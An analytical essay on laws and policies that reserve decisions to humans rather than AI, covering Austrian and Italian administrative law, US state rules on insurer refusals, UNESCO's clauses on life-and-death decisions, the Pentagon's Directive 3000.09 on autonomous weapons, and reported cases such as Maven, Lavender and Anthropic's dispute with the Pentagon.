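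Austria had a stricter rule than Germany. Every formal administrative decision needed a human's approval, even if it involved no discretion. On 23 September 2026 the lower house voted to let authorities issue written decisions entirely by fixed rules or by AI. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen* that approval by the upper house was considered a formality and that the new rules take effect once the law is published. The state secretary for digitalisation gave fee notices and general subsidies as examples. The amendment also provides for "no-stop" procedures, in which an authority provides a benefit that nobody has applied for, modelled on Austria's automatic family allowance (APA-OTS, *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren*, 2026).

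Italy has moved in the opposite direction. Article 14 of Law 132/2025 limits AI in public bodies to a supporting role that respects the "decision-making power of the person", and makes that person solely responsible for every measure in which an authority used AI. It has no exception for routine acts, so on its wording an Italian official should decide even the €35 charge if the town uses AI to prepare it. The effect may be smaller in practice, because the article contains no penalty and Article 3 states that the law creates no obligations for AI systems beyond those in the EU's AI Act.

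### Doctors, therapists and insurers

Italy's law applies the same approach to medicine. Under Article 7, AI may support prevention, diagnosis and the choice of treatment, but the decision "is always left" to members of the medical profession. Patients have a right to know when a doctor is using AI. A related provision sets up a national AI platform to help doctors in daily practice with non-binding suggestions.

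American states have concentrated on health insurers, which often decide whether a treatment is "medically necessary" before they agree to pay for it. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits an AI system, algorithm or other software tool from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or another health professional competent in the clinical issue may determine medical necessity, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each refusal, which is too short to consider any of these. A wilful breach of the law by a health plan is a crime.

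The California statute is usually read as letting software approve treatment. Its sentence on who determines medical necessity would, taken alone, cover approvals too. But the same provision sets standards for software that makes determinations, and an older rule beside it restricts only who may deny or modify a request. Three laws that began to apply in 2026 explicitly concern refusals.

| Law | What a person must decide | May software approve alone? |
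|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1120 (January 2025) | Refusing, delaying or modifying care as not medically necessary | Yes, on the usual reading |
| Texas, SB 815 (plans issued or renewed from January 2026) | Adverse determinations, which software may not make "wholly or partly" | Yes |
| Nebraska, LB 77 (January 2026) | Refusing, delaying or modifying care, for which AI may not be the "sole basis" | Yes |
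| Arizona, HB 2175 (July 2026) | Refusing a claim or a prior authorisation as not medically necessary | Yes |
| Illinois, therapy law (August 2025) | Therapeutic decisions, treatment plans and all therapeutic communication | No |
| Italy, Article 7 (October 2025) | All medical decisions | No |

The four insurance laws differ in how much human involvement they require. Nebraska's "sole basis" has the same weakness as "solely" in Article 22, since a hurried signature might satisfy it. Arizona requires the insurer's medical director to review each refusal individually, exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas's "wholly or partly" is the strictest wording, because it appears to rule out even a machine's recommendation to refuse. None of the four laws applies to employers that pay their staff's medical bills themselves, because federal law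 keeps states from regulating those plans. Such plans cover most Americans who have insurance through a job.

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of August 2025 bars anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and, with some conditions, notes, but they may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, talk to clients therapeutically or detect their emotions. They must also review and approve any treatment plan it generates. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. A client cannot consent to an exception, whereas the GDPR accepts explicit consent as one. The law exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, so it is less clear how it applies to a general chatbot that someone confides in every night.

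### Rules that reserve only the refusal

A one-sided rule like California's assumes that a wrong refusal is worse than a wrong approval. If software wrongly approves a scan, the insurer loses some money, but if it wrongly refuses one, a patient may find out about a tumour six months late. The treating doctor has already recommended the scan, so the patient has a medical opinion even when approval is automatic. Germany made the same choice when it let insurers decide claims automatically if they grant the customer's request.

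The rule also saves doctors a lot of time. If an insurer receives 6,000 requests a week and a proper review takes 12 minutes, doctors would need 1,200 hours to decide them all. If software approves 4,500, doctors would need 300 hours for the rest and would have time to read them.

The doctor knows before opening any of the 1,500 files that the software did not approve the request. Automation bias is therefore likely to be strong, even if the screen shows no recommendation. The insurer could also lengthen the queue by setting the software to approve fewer requests without hiring more doctors, which would leave each doctor less time per file. If the queue included some unmarked requests that the software would have approved, doctors could no longer infer the software's result from a file's presence in the queue. Their decisions on those requests would also show how often doctors refuse care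 that the software would have granted.

Rules that let software approve but not refuse work badly where approving one person means refusing another. If software admits the first 80 applicants to a university with 100 places, people decide who gets the remaining 20, but the software has already denied the other applicants a chance at 80 places. The same goes for social housing, organ transplants and fixed subsidy budgets. In medical insurance, approving one patient is much less likely to mean refusing another, so such rules are easier to defend there.

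### Why judgment should belong to an accountable office

Legislators who reserve judgment and discretion to an office seldom set out the argument for it in full. It runs roughly as follows.

1. Some laws deliberately leave more than one lawful outcome open, because legislators cannot foresee every case.
2. To choose well between those outcomes, somebody has to weigh the particulars of the case, including ones that no rule mentions.
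3. People subject to such a choice are entitled to have somebody answer for it, who gives reasons and faces correction if the reasons are bad.
4. Software cannot answer for a choice. Its developers and buyers answer for the product, not for the reasons in one case.
5. The holder of the office therefore has to make the choice.

The claim that software cannot weigh the particulars of a case applied to more software in 2017 than it does now. A program that applied fixed rules could not take into account a letter from a driver who had lost her job. Current language models can read the letter and respond to circumstances that nobody anticipated, but whether they weigh them well is open to testing.

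The argument therefore depends mostly on accountability, which supports it less than it seems to. A law can make almost anyone answer for a decision. Ministers answer to parliaments for thousands of decisions they never saw, so a head of parking services could answer for waivers refused by software. One reply is that a minister can ask the official for reasons, while an explanation that software generates afterwards may not match what produced the result. That is a good reason to require an authority that can explain the software's result, as the French Constitutional Council did, but not yet a reason to require a human decision.

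To reach that conclusion, the argument needs another premise, that people are owed a decision by someone who can understand what it means to them. Horst Arnold, a Social Democrat in the Bavarian parliament, came close to this premise when he said, according to the Bayerische Staatszeitung, that citizens need decisions made with understanding, not the result of a calculation. The premise is a moral claim, so no study of error rates can confirm or refute it. Someone who cares only about getting the €35 back may reasonably reject it.

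Opponents object that discretion lets in human bias. A prejudiced official has more room to act on that prejudice when the law says "may" than when it dictates the result. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that a Colombian asylum seeker in the Miami immigration court had an 88 per cent chance of success before one judge and a 5 per cent chance before another. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju, Leskovec and colleagues, 2018) used New York records to simulate bail decisions by software. The software could have jailed up to 42 per cent fewer defendants with no increase in crime and with smaller racial disparities. In Bavaria, Herrmann told the opposition that people are not infallible either and make decisions that fail in court.

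Defenders of human discretion can reply that bail is a special case. The New York judges had to predict whether defendants would return to court, and the researchers could check the software's predictions against what released defendants did. No later event shows whether a decision on a hardship waiver was right. A model for waivers could only learn from officials' past decisions, including any prejudices in them, or apply written criteria, which would replace discretion with a rule. Software would at least treat like cases alike, but a bias in it would affect every applicant in the country, whereas an applicant refused by one harsh official may get a more lenient one on appeal.

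The objection is right about predictions. When a discretionary decision depends on a prediction, as bail does, a law that withholds a well-tested estimate from the judge probably keeps some defendants in jail who would otherwise be released. The complete French ban on personality evaluation looks too broad for such decisions. The case for leaving the decision to the office-holder is stronger when the choice is about what is fair, but only if somebody keeps checking those decisions. The judges in Miami had to give reasons and their decisions could be appealed, but the gap between 5 and 88 per cent came to light only when researchers obtained the records and counted.

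## Life, death and irreversibility: UNESCO's Recommendation

UNESCO's Recommendation reserves decisions to humans based on how serious the outcome is and whether it can be reversed. The decision-maker's position makes no difference, so the same rule applies to hospitals, courts and carmakers.

Paragraph 36 of UNESCO's Recommendation ends, "As a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems." Paragraph 26, on choosing an AI method that suits its purpose, states that "final human determination should apply" if the impact of a decision is "irreversible or difficult to reverse", or if the situation "may involve life and death decisions".

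### Two criteria, not one

Paragraph 26 considers both whether a decision is irreversible and whether it involves life and death. These criteria overlap because death is irreversible, but each covers decisions that the other misses. If a national archive lets software choose which old tapes to wipe, and it wipes the only recording of an extinct language, nobody can restore the tape. No life was at stake, so only the criterion of irreversibility applies. If software sends the nearest ambulance to a sprained ankle instead of a heart attack, a controller can redirect it a minute later. That decision is easy to reverse, but it was a life and death decision from the start.

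The words "difficult to reverse" widen the rule. A deported family can sometimes return, and a court can release someone it wrongly imprisoned, but neither happens quickly or without lasting harm. UNESCO gives no measure of difficulty, while Canada's directive sorts systems into four levels. It is unclear, for example, whether paying compensation counts as reversing a decision. The clause also covers only decisions that "are understood" to have such an impact, without saying whose understanding counts. If the agency making the decision is the judge of this, it has the same reason as a Canadian department to class its refusals as reversible.

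Paragraph 40 also uses reversibility, but with a lower threshold. If an AI application's effect on its user is not temporary, easily reversible or otherwise low-risk, a meaningful explanation should accompany the decision. An online refusal that takes a month to correct might therefore require an explanation but not a human decision.

Earlier texts on robots treated reversibility as an engineering matter. A European code of conduct for robotics engineers, reprinted by the Australian consultant Roger Clarke, recommends programming robots with a model of which actions they can undo and how. UNESCO instead uses reversibility to determine whether a person should decide.

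### How the clauses were written

In March 2020 UNESCO's director-general appointed 24 independent experts to draft the recommendation. Their 15 May text, UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), contained neither clause. The reference to life and death first appeared in September, in UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), after a public consultation that produced more than 50,000 comments.

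| Text | Decisions that call for final human determination | Relying on AI |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | None | Humans sometimes "have to share control" |
| September 2020 | Life and death | Humans sometimes "have to rely on" AI |
| June 2021 | Irreversible, difficult to reverse, or possibly life and death | Humans sometimes "choose to rely on" AI, but "as a rule" do not cede life and death decisions |
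| November 2021 (adopted) | As in June 2021 | As in June 2021 |

UNESCO added the wording on irreversible decisions last. On 30 April 2021, the human rights organisation Global Partners Digital was still quoting a clause limited to life and death. Its *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021) called this "a very narrow set of circumstances" and proposed requiring or offering a final human decision wherever AI seriously affects someone's human rights, for example in criminal sentencing. Both clauses had their final wording by 25 June, in UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

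Government delegates made the change while working through more than 300 amendments in 12 days of talks. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) names the states behind many of the disputed proposals, but not behind this one. According to *UNESCOのAI倫理勧告* (2022), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, Russia, China and others suggested further technical changes at the General Conference that November, but the substance stayed the same.

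The new criterion partly met GPD's objection. Nobody can give back years spent in prison, so sentencing now arguably falls under paragraph 26. In a follow-up that August, GPD concentrated on paragraph 36 and still found it too weak. It wanted human determination and oversight wherever an AI decision might have legal effects or serious implications for human rights. That would have moved UNESCO's threshold close to the one in Article 22 of the GDPR. A €35 parking charge has a legal effect, so it would have come under the same rule as the withdrawal of life support.

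### What "as a rule" and "ceded" permit

"As a rule" leaves room for exceptions, but the recommendation does not list any or name a body that can grant them. The rest of paragraph 36 comes closest to a test. Under it, humans may choose to rely on AI "for reasons of efficacy" and may cede control "in limited contexts", as long as the decision to cede it remains theirs.

Ceding a decision means handing it over, which goes further than asking for advice. A doctor who reads a program's prognosis and then decides has not ceded the decision. One who always follows the program may have done so in practice, but the Recommendation has no equivalent of the European authorities' test for token human involvement.

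The two clauses also conflict, because paragraph 26 omits the words "as a rule". A better reading allows an exception to final human determination only if waiting for a person would defeat the purpose of the decision. This fits the reference to efficacy and paragraph 11, which calls for weighing conflicting principles in context and in proportion. Treating the choice to switch a system on as the final human determination would also reconcile the clauses, but somebody always makes that choice, so paragraph 26 would prohibit almost nothing. That reading would also revive the bank's lawyers' argument that humans decided every loan when they set the limit.

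The rules on responsibility have no such exceptions. Under paragraph 35, states should ensure that it is always possible to attribute ethical and legal responsibility to "physical persons or to existing legal entities". Legal entities include companies and hospital trusts, so a hospital can be responsible for a decision that none of its doctors made. Paragraph 42 adds that responsibility should correspond to each party's role in the life of the system. This wording, added after the September 2020 draft, makes it harder to blame a nurse for a fault in the manufacturer's software.

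Delegates also agreed that AI systems should not have legal personality, because a machine that could be liable in its own right might shield the people behind it. Japan commented that it was important to leave the question open. People therefore remain responsible for a decision even in the exceptional cases where they may hand it over to an AI system.

### Five cases from medicine and road safety

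An implanted defibrillator monitors the heart's rhythm and gives a shock when it detects a lethal one. The patient may be unconscious within seconds and dead within minutes, so the device would be useless if it had to wait for a doctor's approval. This is the clearest exception to paragraph 36. A cardiologist still makes an important decision beforehand by setting the heart rate at which the device intervenes. In MADIT-RIT, a trial of 1,500 patients published in 2012, devices set to treat only rates of 200 beats a minute or more gave far fewer unnecessary treatments than conventionally programmed ones, and about half as many patients died.

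It is unclear whether a defibrillator counts as an AI system. UNESCO declines to give a single definition, but paragraph 2 describes systems with "a capacity to learn and to perform cognitive tasks". A device that compares the heartbeat with fixed limits does not learn, but a newer one might use a model trained on thousands of recordings. The clauses might apply only to the newer device, even though both make the same decision about the same patient.

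Automatic emergency braking works in even less time. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 16 metres in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h. A driver who needs a second and a half to react will have covered 21 metres before touching the brake. A system that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes hard on a dry road stops the car in about 15 metres. If a human had to approve the braking, the car would hit the pedestrian at full speed and could kill them. The system can also brake for a shadow and cause a collision from behind, so its decisions carry some risk of death.

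Allocating ventilators is different because there is usually time to think. If three patients need the last two machines, a doctor has several minutes to choose, and often longer. New York's 2015 guidelines use a clinical score to compare patients, but assign the decision to a triage officer or committee rather than to the doctor treating them. Under paragraph 36, software could calculate the score but should not allocate the machines. The case for an exception is weak even in an epidemic, since the hospital can appoint more triage officers.

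An ambulance dispatch queue is harder to classify. Suppose 40 callers are waiting and six ambulances are free. A dispatcher can confirm where the next ambulance goes, but cannot reconsider the order of all 40 calls each time a new one arrives. Software that ranks a caller 31st may have determined that person's chances of survival before any human looks at the call. Having a human confirm each dispatch therefore fits the wording of paragraph 26 better than its purpose.

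Giving a person the final decision can also lead to deaths. In a randomised trial at Copenhagen's emergency medical services, published in 2021, software that analysed calls recognised more cardiac arrests than unaided dispatchers did, but it also raised many more false alarms. Dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more arrests than colleagues without them. If the software had sent ambulances by itself, they would have reached some patients sooner, but every false alarm would have taken an ambulance from someone else. The trial is therefore stronger evidence for training dispatchers better in how to use the alerts than for removing them from the decision.

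Withdrawing life support is both irreversible and a matter of life and death, and there are often days to decide. A program may estimate that an unconscious patient has a 2 per cent chance of recovery. If doctors routinely withdraw support at that level, the patients die and the records appear to confirm the estimate, even if it was wrong. A human decision is therefore useful only if the doctor has evidence other than the program's estimate. UNESCO does not specify which human should decide, so national law has to determine whether the doctor, the family or a court does.

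The World Health Organization (WHO) issued guidance on AI in health in June 2021, five months before UNESCO adopted its Recommendation. Under the WHO's principle of protecting autonomy, humans should remain in full control of health-care systems and medical decisions. This is broader than UNESCO's clauses because it covers routine prescriptions as well as decisions about who gets the last ventilator. Taken literally, it would rule out implanted defibrillators, which deliver shocks automatically, but the WHO accepts that the degree of oversight can depend on the risk, as long as the oversight is meaningful. Clinicians can also decide beforehand whether to use a system for a particular kind of decision. Like UNESCO's Recommendation, the guidance is not binding. The WHO's 2024 guidance on large AI models warns about automation bias among health workers.

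### Killing, letting die and risking death

UNESCO does not define a "life and death decision". The narrowest reading, a decision to kill, is hard to defend because people commonly use the phrase for medical choices such as who gets a ventilator. That reading would exclude such choices, since a hospital that gives the machine to someone else lets a patient die but does not kill anyone. It would include attacks with weapons, although the recommendation covers AI only within UNESCO's mandate, so its bearing on warfare is doubtful.

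No state could comply with paragraph 26 if "life and death decisions" covered every act that carries a risk of death, though the words "may involve" give that reading some support. A person would have to decide every change of a traffic light and every adjustment to a city's water treatment, and automatic emergency braking would be allowed only by exception.

The most workable reading lies between the two, and treats a life and death decision as one about whether somebody survives. It covers the ventilator, life support and the choice between two urgent ambulance calls, whether the result would count as killing or as letting die. It also covers the defibrillator, which then needs the exception for speed. Ordinary emergency braking probably falls outside, because the system only tries to avoid a collision, but a car whose software chose which of two pedestrians to hit would fall inside.

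Like Article 22's test of individual effects, this reading misses small risks spread over many people. If a health service lets software lengthen the interval between cancer screenings for 100,000 women, and this causes one additional death per 10,000 women, ten more women will die, but nobody will have decided whether any particular woman survives. The irreversibility criterion can cover such decisions, because the deaths are irreversible even if nobody can predict who will die. But it applies only if the health service has estimated the effect, because the clause depends on how the impact is "understood".

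### What states have to do, and who has adopted the rule

States apply the recommendation voluntarily, but UNESCO's constitution requires them to submit it to their competent authorities, normally within a year, and to report on what they have done about it. A government can do both without changing any law on life and death decisions. Russia proposed the words "on a voluntary basis", which did not change this legal position. Several other states thought the point was already implied.

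Monitoring was more contentious. Under paragraph 49, UNESCO helps "interested" states assess how ready they are to implement the recommendation in areas such as law, education, infrastructure and technology. It also offers a method for assessing the ethical impact of particular AI systems. Russia objected that the text put too much emphasis on evaluation, which it did not regard as UNESCO's job, and wanted both tools available only on request. Dozens of governments have used the readiness assessment since UNESCO published it in 2023.

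The assessment is of limited use for enforcing the clauses because it examines a country's institutions, not individual decisions. A country could have a good AI strategy and well-trained regulators while one of its hospitals let software allocate ventilators. UNESCO would probably hear of this only if the government reported it or a journalist found out, and could not fine the hospital or order it to stop.

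The clearest adopter of the rule is the United Nations itself. UNSCEB's *Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in the United Nations* (2022), which UNESCO helped to draft, guide UN organisations in their own use of AI. As quoted by eTrade for all, a partnership on online trade in developing countries, they extend paragraph 36 to "other decisions affecting fundamental human rights of individuals" and replace "should not" with "must not", but keep "as a rule". This wording comes close to what GPD had asked for. If a UN agency used software to choose which refugee families lose their food aid, the families could point to this clause even if nobody was likely to starve.

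No state is known to have copied either clause into a statute. Some national rules lead to similar results by other criteria. Italy reserves all medical decisions to the medical profession, so an Italian doctor must decide about the ventilator whether or not a life is at stake. The United Arab Emirates' AI Office applies its ethics policy to "significant decisions", which can greatly affect individuals or society, and to a more serious subset called "critical decisions". This resembles UNESCO's concern with grave outcomes, but the category does not depend on death or irreversibility.

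The United States attended the 2021 negotiations as an observer, rejoined UNESCO in 2023 and has since decided to leave again at the end of December 2026. The Japanese National Commission for UNESCO's *第43回ユネスコ総会について（答申案） 概要* (2025) mentions the announced withdrawal and proposes that Japan cooperate more closely with the organisation. The withdrawal does not change the legal obligations of American hospitals and carmakers, but their government will no longer have to report to UNESCO on what it has done.

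## Human judgment over the use of force: US military policy

UNESCO's clauses on life and death probably do not apply on the battlefield. Directive 3000.09 does, but its criterion is whether a person or the weapon selects the target, rather than the gravity of the outcome, since almost any weapon can kill. The directive does not require a human to approve each target.

The Pentagon issued the first edition of Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, in November 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023) credits the United States as the first country to publish such a detailed policy. Breaking Defense reported that the January 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added ethical principles, a flow chart and a working group, but no major new limits. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office oversaw the revision, called it "not a major policy change".

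### Who selects the target

The Department of Defense's current directive, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), distinguishes autonomous weapons, which select their own targets once activated, from semi-autonomous weapons, which are "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected.

The word "intended" makes the category depend partly on how people plan to use a weapon. Some homing missiles find their target only after launch. The directive counts them as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that only the chosen target is in the seeker's view when the seeker switches on. If a crew fired the same missile into a busy strait to hit whatever ship it found, the missile would be selecting the target.

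Two wording changes in 2023 are less alarming than they look. The 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, referred to a "human operator", while the new one says "an operator". The glossary still requires that operator to be a person. The new edition also omits a 2012 requirement that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms not start selecting their own targets if they lose contact with the operator. A drone that starts choosing targets when the enemy jams its radio link now counts as having an autonomous mode, so it needs the senior approval described below.

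The directive excludes cyberspace capabilities, so it does not cover malware that chooses by itself which computers to disable, even if one of them runs a hospital's ventilators. It also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so on its face it does not cover software that recommends targets to a headquarters. It does cover non-kinetic force applied by a weapon system, such as jamming from an armed drone.

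### A rule about design

Designers must allow the people who command and operate a weapon to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Like Article 14 of the AI Act, this is mainly a duty to build something that people can supervise. The people who authorise or operate the weapon have a separate duty to use it with appropriate care and to follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and their rules of engagement.

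Suppose a commander sends ten munitions to search 20 square kilometres for enemy air-defence radars for 30 minutes, and each munition picks its own radar. The commander has judged which enemy to attack, where, when and with what, and that can satisfy the directive. The directive does not require a human "in the loop" in the usual sense of that phrase, although NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes an official who described the policy that way.

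The directive requires the weapon to complete its attacks within a period and an area that match the commander's and operator's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or request further input from the operator. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, see its status and switch its functions on and off. The services must test the weapon against opponents who adapt, and certify that its operators have had the necessary training.

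The policy allows for some risk that a weapon will hit the wrong target. The department defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and it decides for itself what is acceptable.

### Two approvals, four exemptions and a waiver

Three officials take part in each of the two senior reviews, which come before formal development and before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The under secretary for research joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

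Before development, the officials must verify that the design allows appropriate human judgment, keeps the weapon within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. They must also verify that there is a credible test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, tests must have shown that the weapon works in realistic conditions, that operators can use it lawfully, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. There must also be a monitoring scheme and a full legal review.

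In most programmes, formal development starts only after the preliminary design review, so engineers can build an experimental weapon before senior officials review it. Putting a prototype into operational use, however, counts as fielding. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, mission, operating environment, targets or likely countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

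Four classes of weapon skip the senior review:

1. semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
2. supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attack, and fire only at materiel (equipment, as opposed to people);
3. supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against materiel;
4. autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some jammers.

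The exemption covers only the senior review. The rules on human judgment, testing and legal review still apply, and the department has to document why a weapon is exempt.

In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review at the request of any one of four officials. The directive does not define urgency or set a time limit for waivers. The 2012 edition excluded the legal review from the waiver. The 2023 edition dropped that exclusion, but another paragraph that the waiver does not cover still requires legal reviews of all such weapons.

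The duty to tell Congress of waivers comes from Section 1061 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026. The section also adds legal reviews to an earlier requirement to report on lethal autonomous weapons, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. The Institute for Law & AI counts the waiver provision among the act's notable AI measures.

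Nobody outside the department can say how demanding the review is. In March 2019, more than six years after the first edition, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. In August 2023, a senior official told DefenseScoop (2023) that the process had begun but the details were classified.

### Three weapons in the review

A missile-defence gun on a warship is the easiest case. If radar detects a missile 24 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres a second, the crew has 80 seconds to respond. If eight missiles arrive together and one operator must approve each shot, that leaves ten seconds per missile, without allowing any time for the gun to fire. In automatic mode, the gun selects and engages targets without further human input, which makes it an autonomous weapon. US policy exempts it from senior review because it defends a crewed ship, fires at materiel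 and has a supervisor who can stop it.

People exercise judgment by deciding when to switch the gun to automatic and when to switch it back. A crewed aircraft could be a hard case because "materiel" can describe the aircraft even with a pilot inside. The 2012 edition instead ruled out "selecting humans as targets", which raises the same difficulty. Human approval does not prevent every mistake. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people.

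A loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target to crash into, can be semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on how it is used. If the operator watches the video and picks out one truck, the munition is semi-autonomous and exempt. If the operator sends it to search 25 square kilometres for any launcher of a certain model, it is autonomous, because a vehicle model is a type of target rather than a specific group. Because the munition is attacking rather than defending, no exemption applies and it must pass both reviews.

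Many munitions could operate in either semi-autonomous or autonomous mode, and the directive requires the review for any weapon that has both. But a manufacturer may sell a weapon as semi-autonomous when its software can do more, as Just Security found with the Altius. Commanders need specific approval to use or modify a weapon outside the exemptions, so compliance in such cases depends on units in combat not enabling a function that would help them.

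A drone that searches an area for people carrying rifles and attacks them by itself would need both approvals, but the directive does not ban it. No exemption applies, even if a supervisor can abort every attack, because the drone targets people with lethal force. According to Breaking Defense, Horowitz said in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

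In the review, the law of war would be harder to satisfy than the directive itself. A person with a rifle may be a farmer, and a fighter who drops the rifle and surrenders is no longer a lawful target. Even a low error rate can also lead the drone to mark many civilians where they far outnumber fighters. Suppose it observes a town of 5,000 people, 50 of them fighters. If it recognises 98 per cent of the fighters and mistakes 2 per cent of the civilians for fighters, it will mark 49 fighters and 99 civilians, so about two-thirds of the people it marks will be civilians. The same drone might perform well along a trench line with no civilians nearby. The reviewers could approve it for that setting only, and using it in the town would then require a new review.

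| Weapon | Category | Senior review | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun in automatic mode, supervised | Autonomous | None | When to switch it on, and whether to stop it |
| Loitering munition, operator picks the vehicle | Semi-autonomous | None | Each vehicle |
| Loitering munition that searches for a model of vehicle | Autonomous | Twice | Area, time and type of target |
| Drone that finds and attacks armed people | Autonomous | Twice | Area, time and description of the target |
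| Drone that marks people, operator confirms each | Semi-autonomous | None | Each person, however briefly |

The last row shows the directive's weak point. A drone that marks the same 148 people in the town and waits for an operator to click on each one needs no senior review, even though an operator who clicks every two seconds will kill the same 99 civilians. The operator still has to act with appropriate care, but the directive has no equivalent of the European test for distinguishing a real decision from a token one.

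### Whether "appropriate" is a standard

Human Rights Watch objected that the 2023 edition left key terms ambiguous and made some definitions worse, and it also criticised the waiver. The glossary does not define "appropriate", the most important term. A commander who chose every target and one who chose only a region and a date could both claim to have exercised an appropriate level of judgment. Dozens of states want a treaty that requires "meaningful human control" instead.

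A 2018 US government paper calls "appropriate" a flexible term and defends it on the grounds that the right level of human judgment varies between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. The ship's gun supports this argument, because a rule that a human must approve each target would leave the crew defenceless against a salvo. Nobody campaigning for stricter rules seems to want that result.

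The defence shows that the level of human judgment must vary, but the department could still write the levels down. Its exemptions already do some of this by treating supervised defence against missiles differently from attacks on people. It could add a minimum for each class, for example that an operator must select every person a weapon attacks outside a defined combat zone. Canada's directive similarly reserves final decisions to humans only at its upper two levels. The department has preferred to let three officials at a time decide the question in private.

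Human Rights Watch is therefore right about the phrase, but less so about the directive as a whole. The directive's limits on time and area, its testing requirements and its legal review restrict a weapon even if no one can define "appropriate". Their weakness is that the department interprets them and outsiders learn little about how.

### Approving targets at speed

The directive focuses on weapons that select targets without human intervention. But two disturbing recent reports concern systems where people approved the targets, at least formally.

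On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. American forces used Maven, a Palantir system that combines intelligence and helps staff find and process targets. It helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that one strike killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab.

There is little doubt that the deaths occurred, but their cause remains uncertain. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had published no findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly used Claude, a model from the AI company Anthropic, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not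 know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

The pace alone is weak evidence that people did not check the targets carefully. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, which sounds like the Cigna doctors signing refusals. But if a careful check takes ten minutes, the whole list takes 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people, and a large headquarters has that many. Staff may also have checked many targets weeks before the war. Mistakes would still be possible, because a building that was military at the last check may since have become a school. To judge what happened, an investigator would need to know how old the information was, who rechecked it, and whether anyone who raised a doubt could stop the strike.

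Reports about Israel's Lavender system describe human review that was closer to a formality. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who alleged that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It said the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently. No court or public inquiry has settled which account is right.

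If the officers' account is accurate, reviewing all 37,000 names took about 206 hours, and about 3,700 people on the list were not militants. A reviewer who checked only each target's sex would have missed almost all of those errors, since most of the people wrongly marked were presumably men. That reviewer would have approved each target without judging whether the person was a fighter.

Directive 3000.09 does not bind Israel, but an American system that worked as the officers described would not need senior review, because a person selects each target. It might not even count as a weapon system. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole chain of software that fuses sensor data and picks targets as a weapon system in its own right. Senator Gallego (2026) raised the same gap in a letter to the defence secretary, asking how a new directive would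 prevent friendly fire caused by targeting recommendations from decision-support systems.

The CSIS proposal would bring such software into the review, but it would not by itself improve the decisions. To improve them, the directive would need to add requirements for the person at the screen, such as a minimum time per target, a date on every piece of intelligence, and planted errors to test whether reviewers notice them. The Dutch regulator recommends planted errors for checks on office software, and a targeting cell has stronger reasons to use them.

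### A company's limits and the Pentagon's

For a few months in 2026, the strictest rule on autonomous weapons in the US military was arguably a contract term under which Anthropic barred the Pentagon from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, but did not reject the weapons in principle.

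In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". The Pentagon said it did not want to use AI for either of the purposes Anthropic refused, but that a supplier could not decide which lawful operations to support. On 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Hegseth then directed the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

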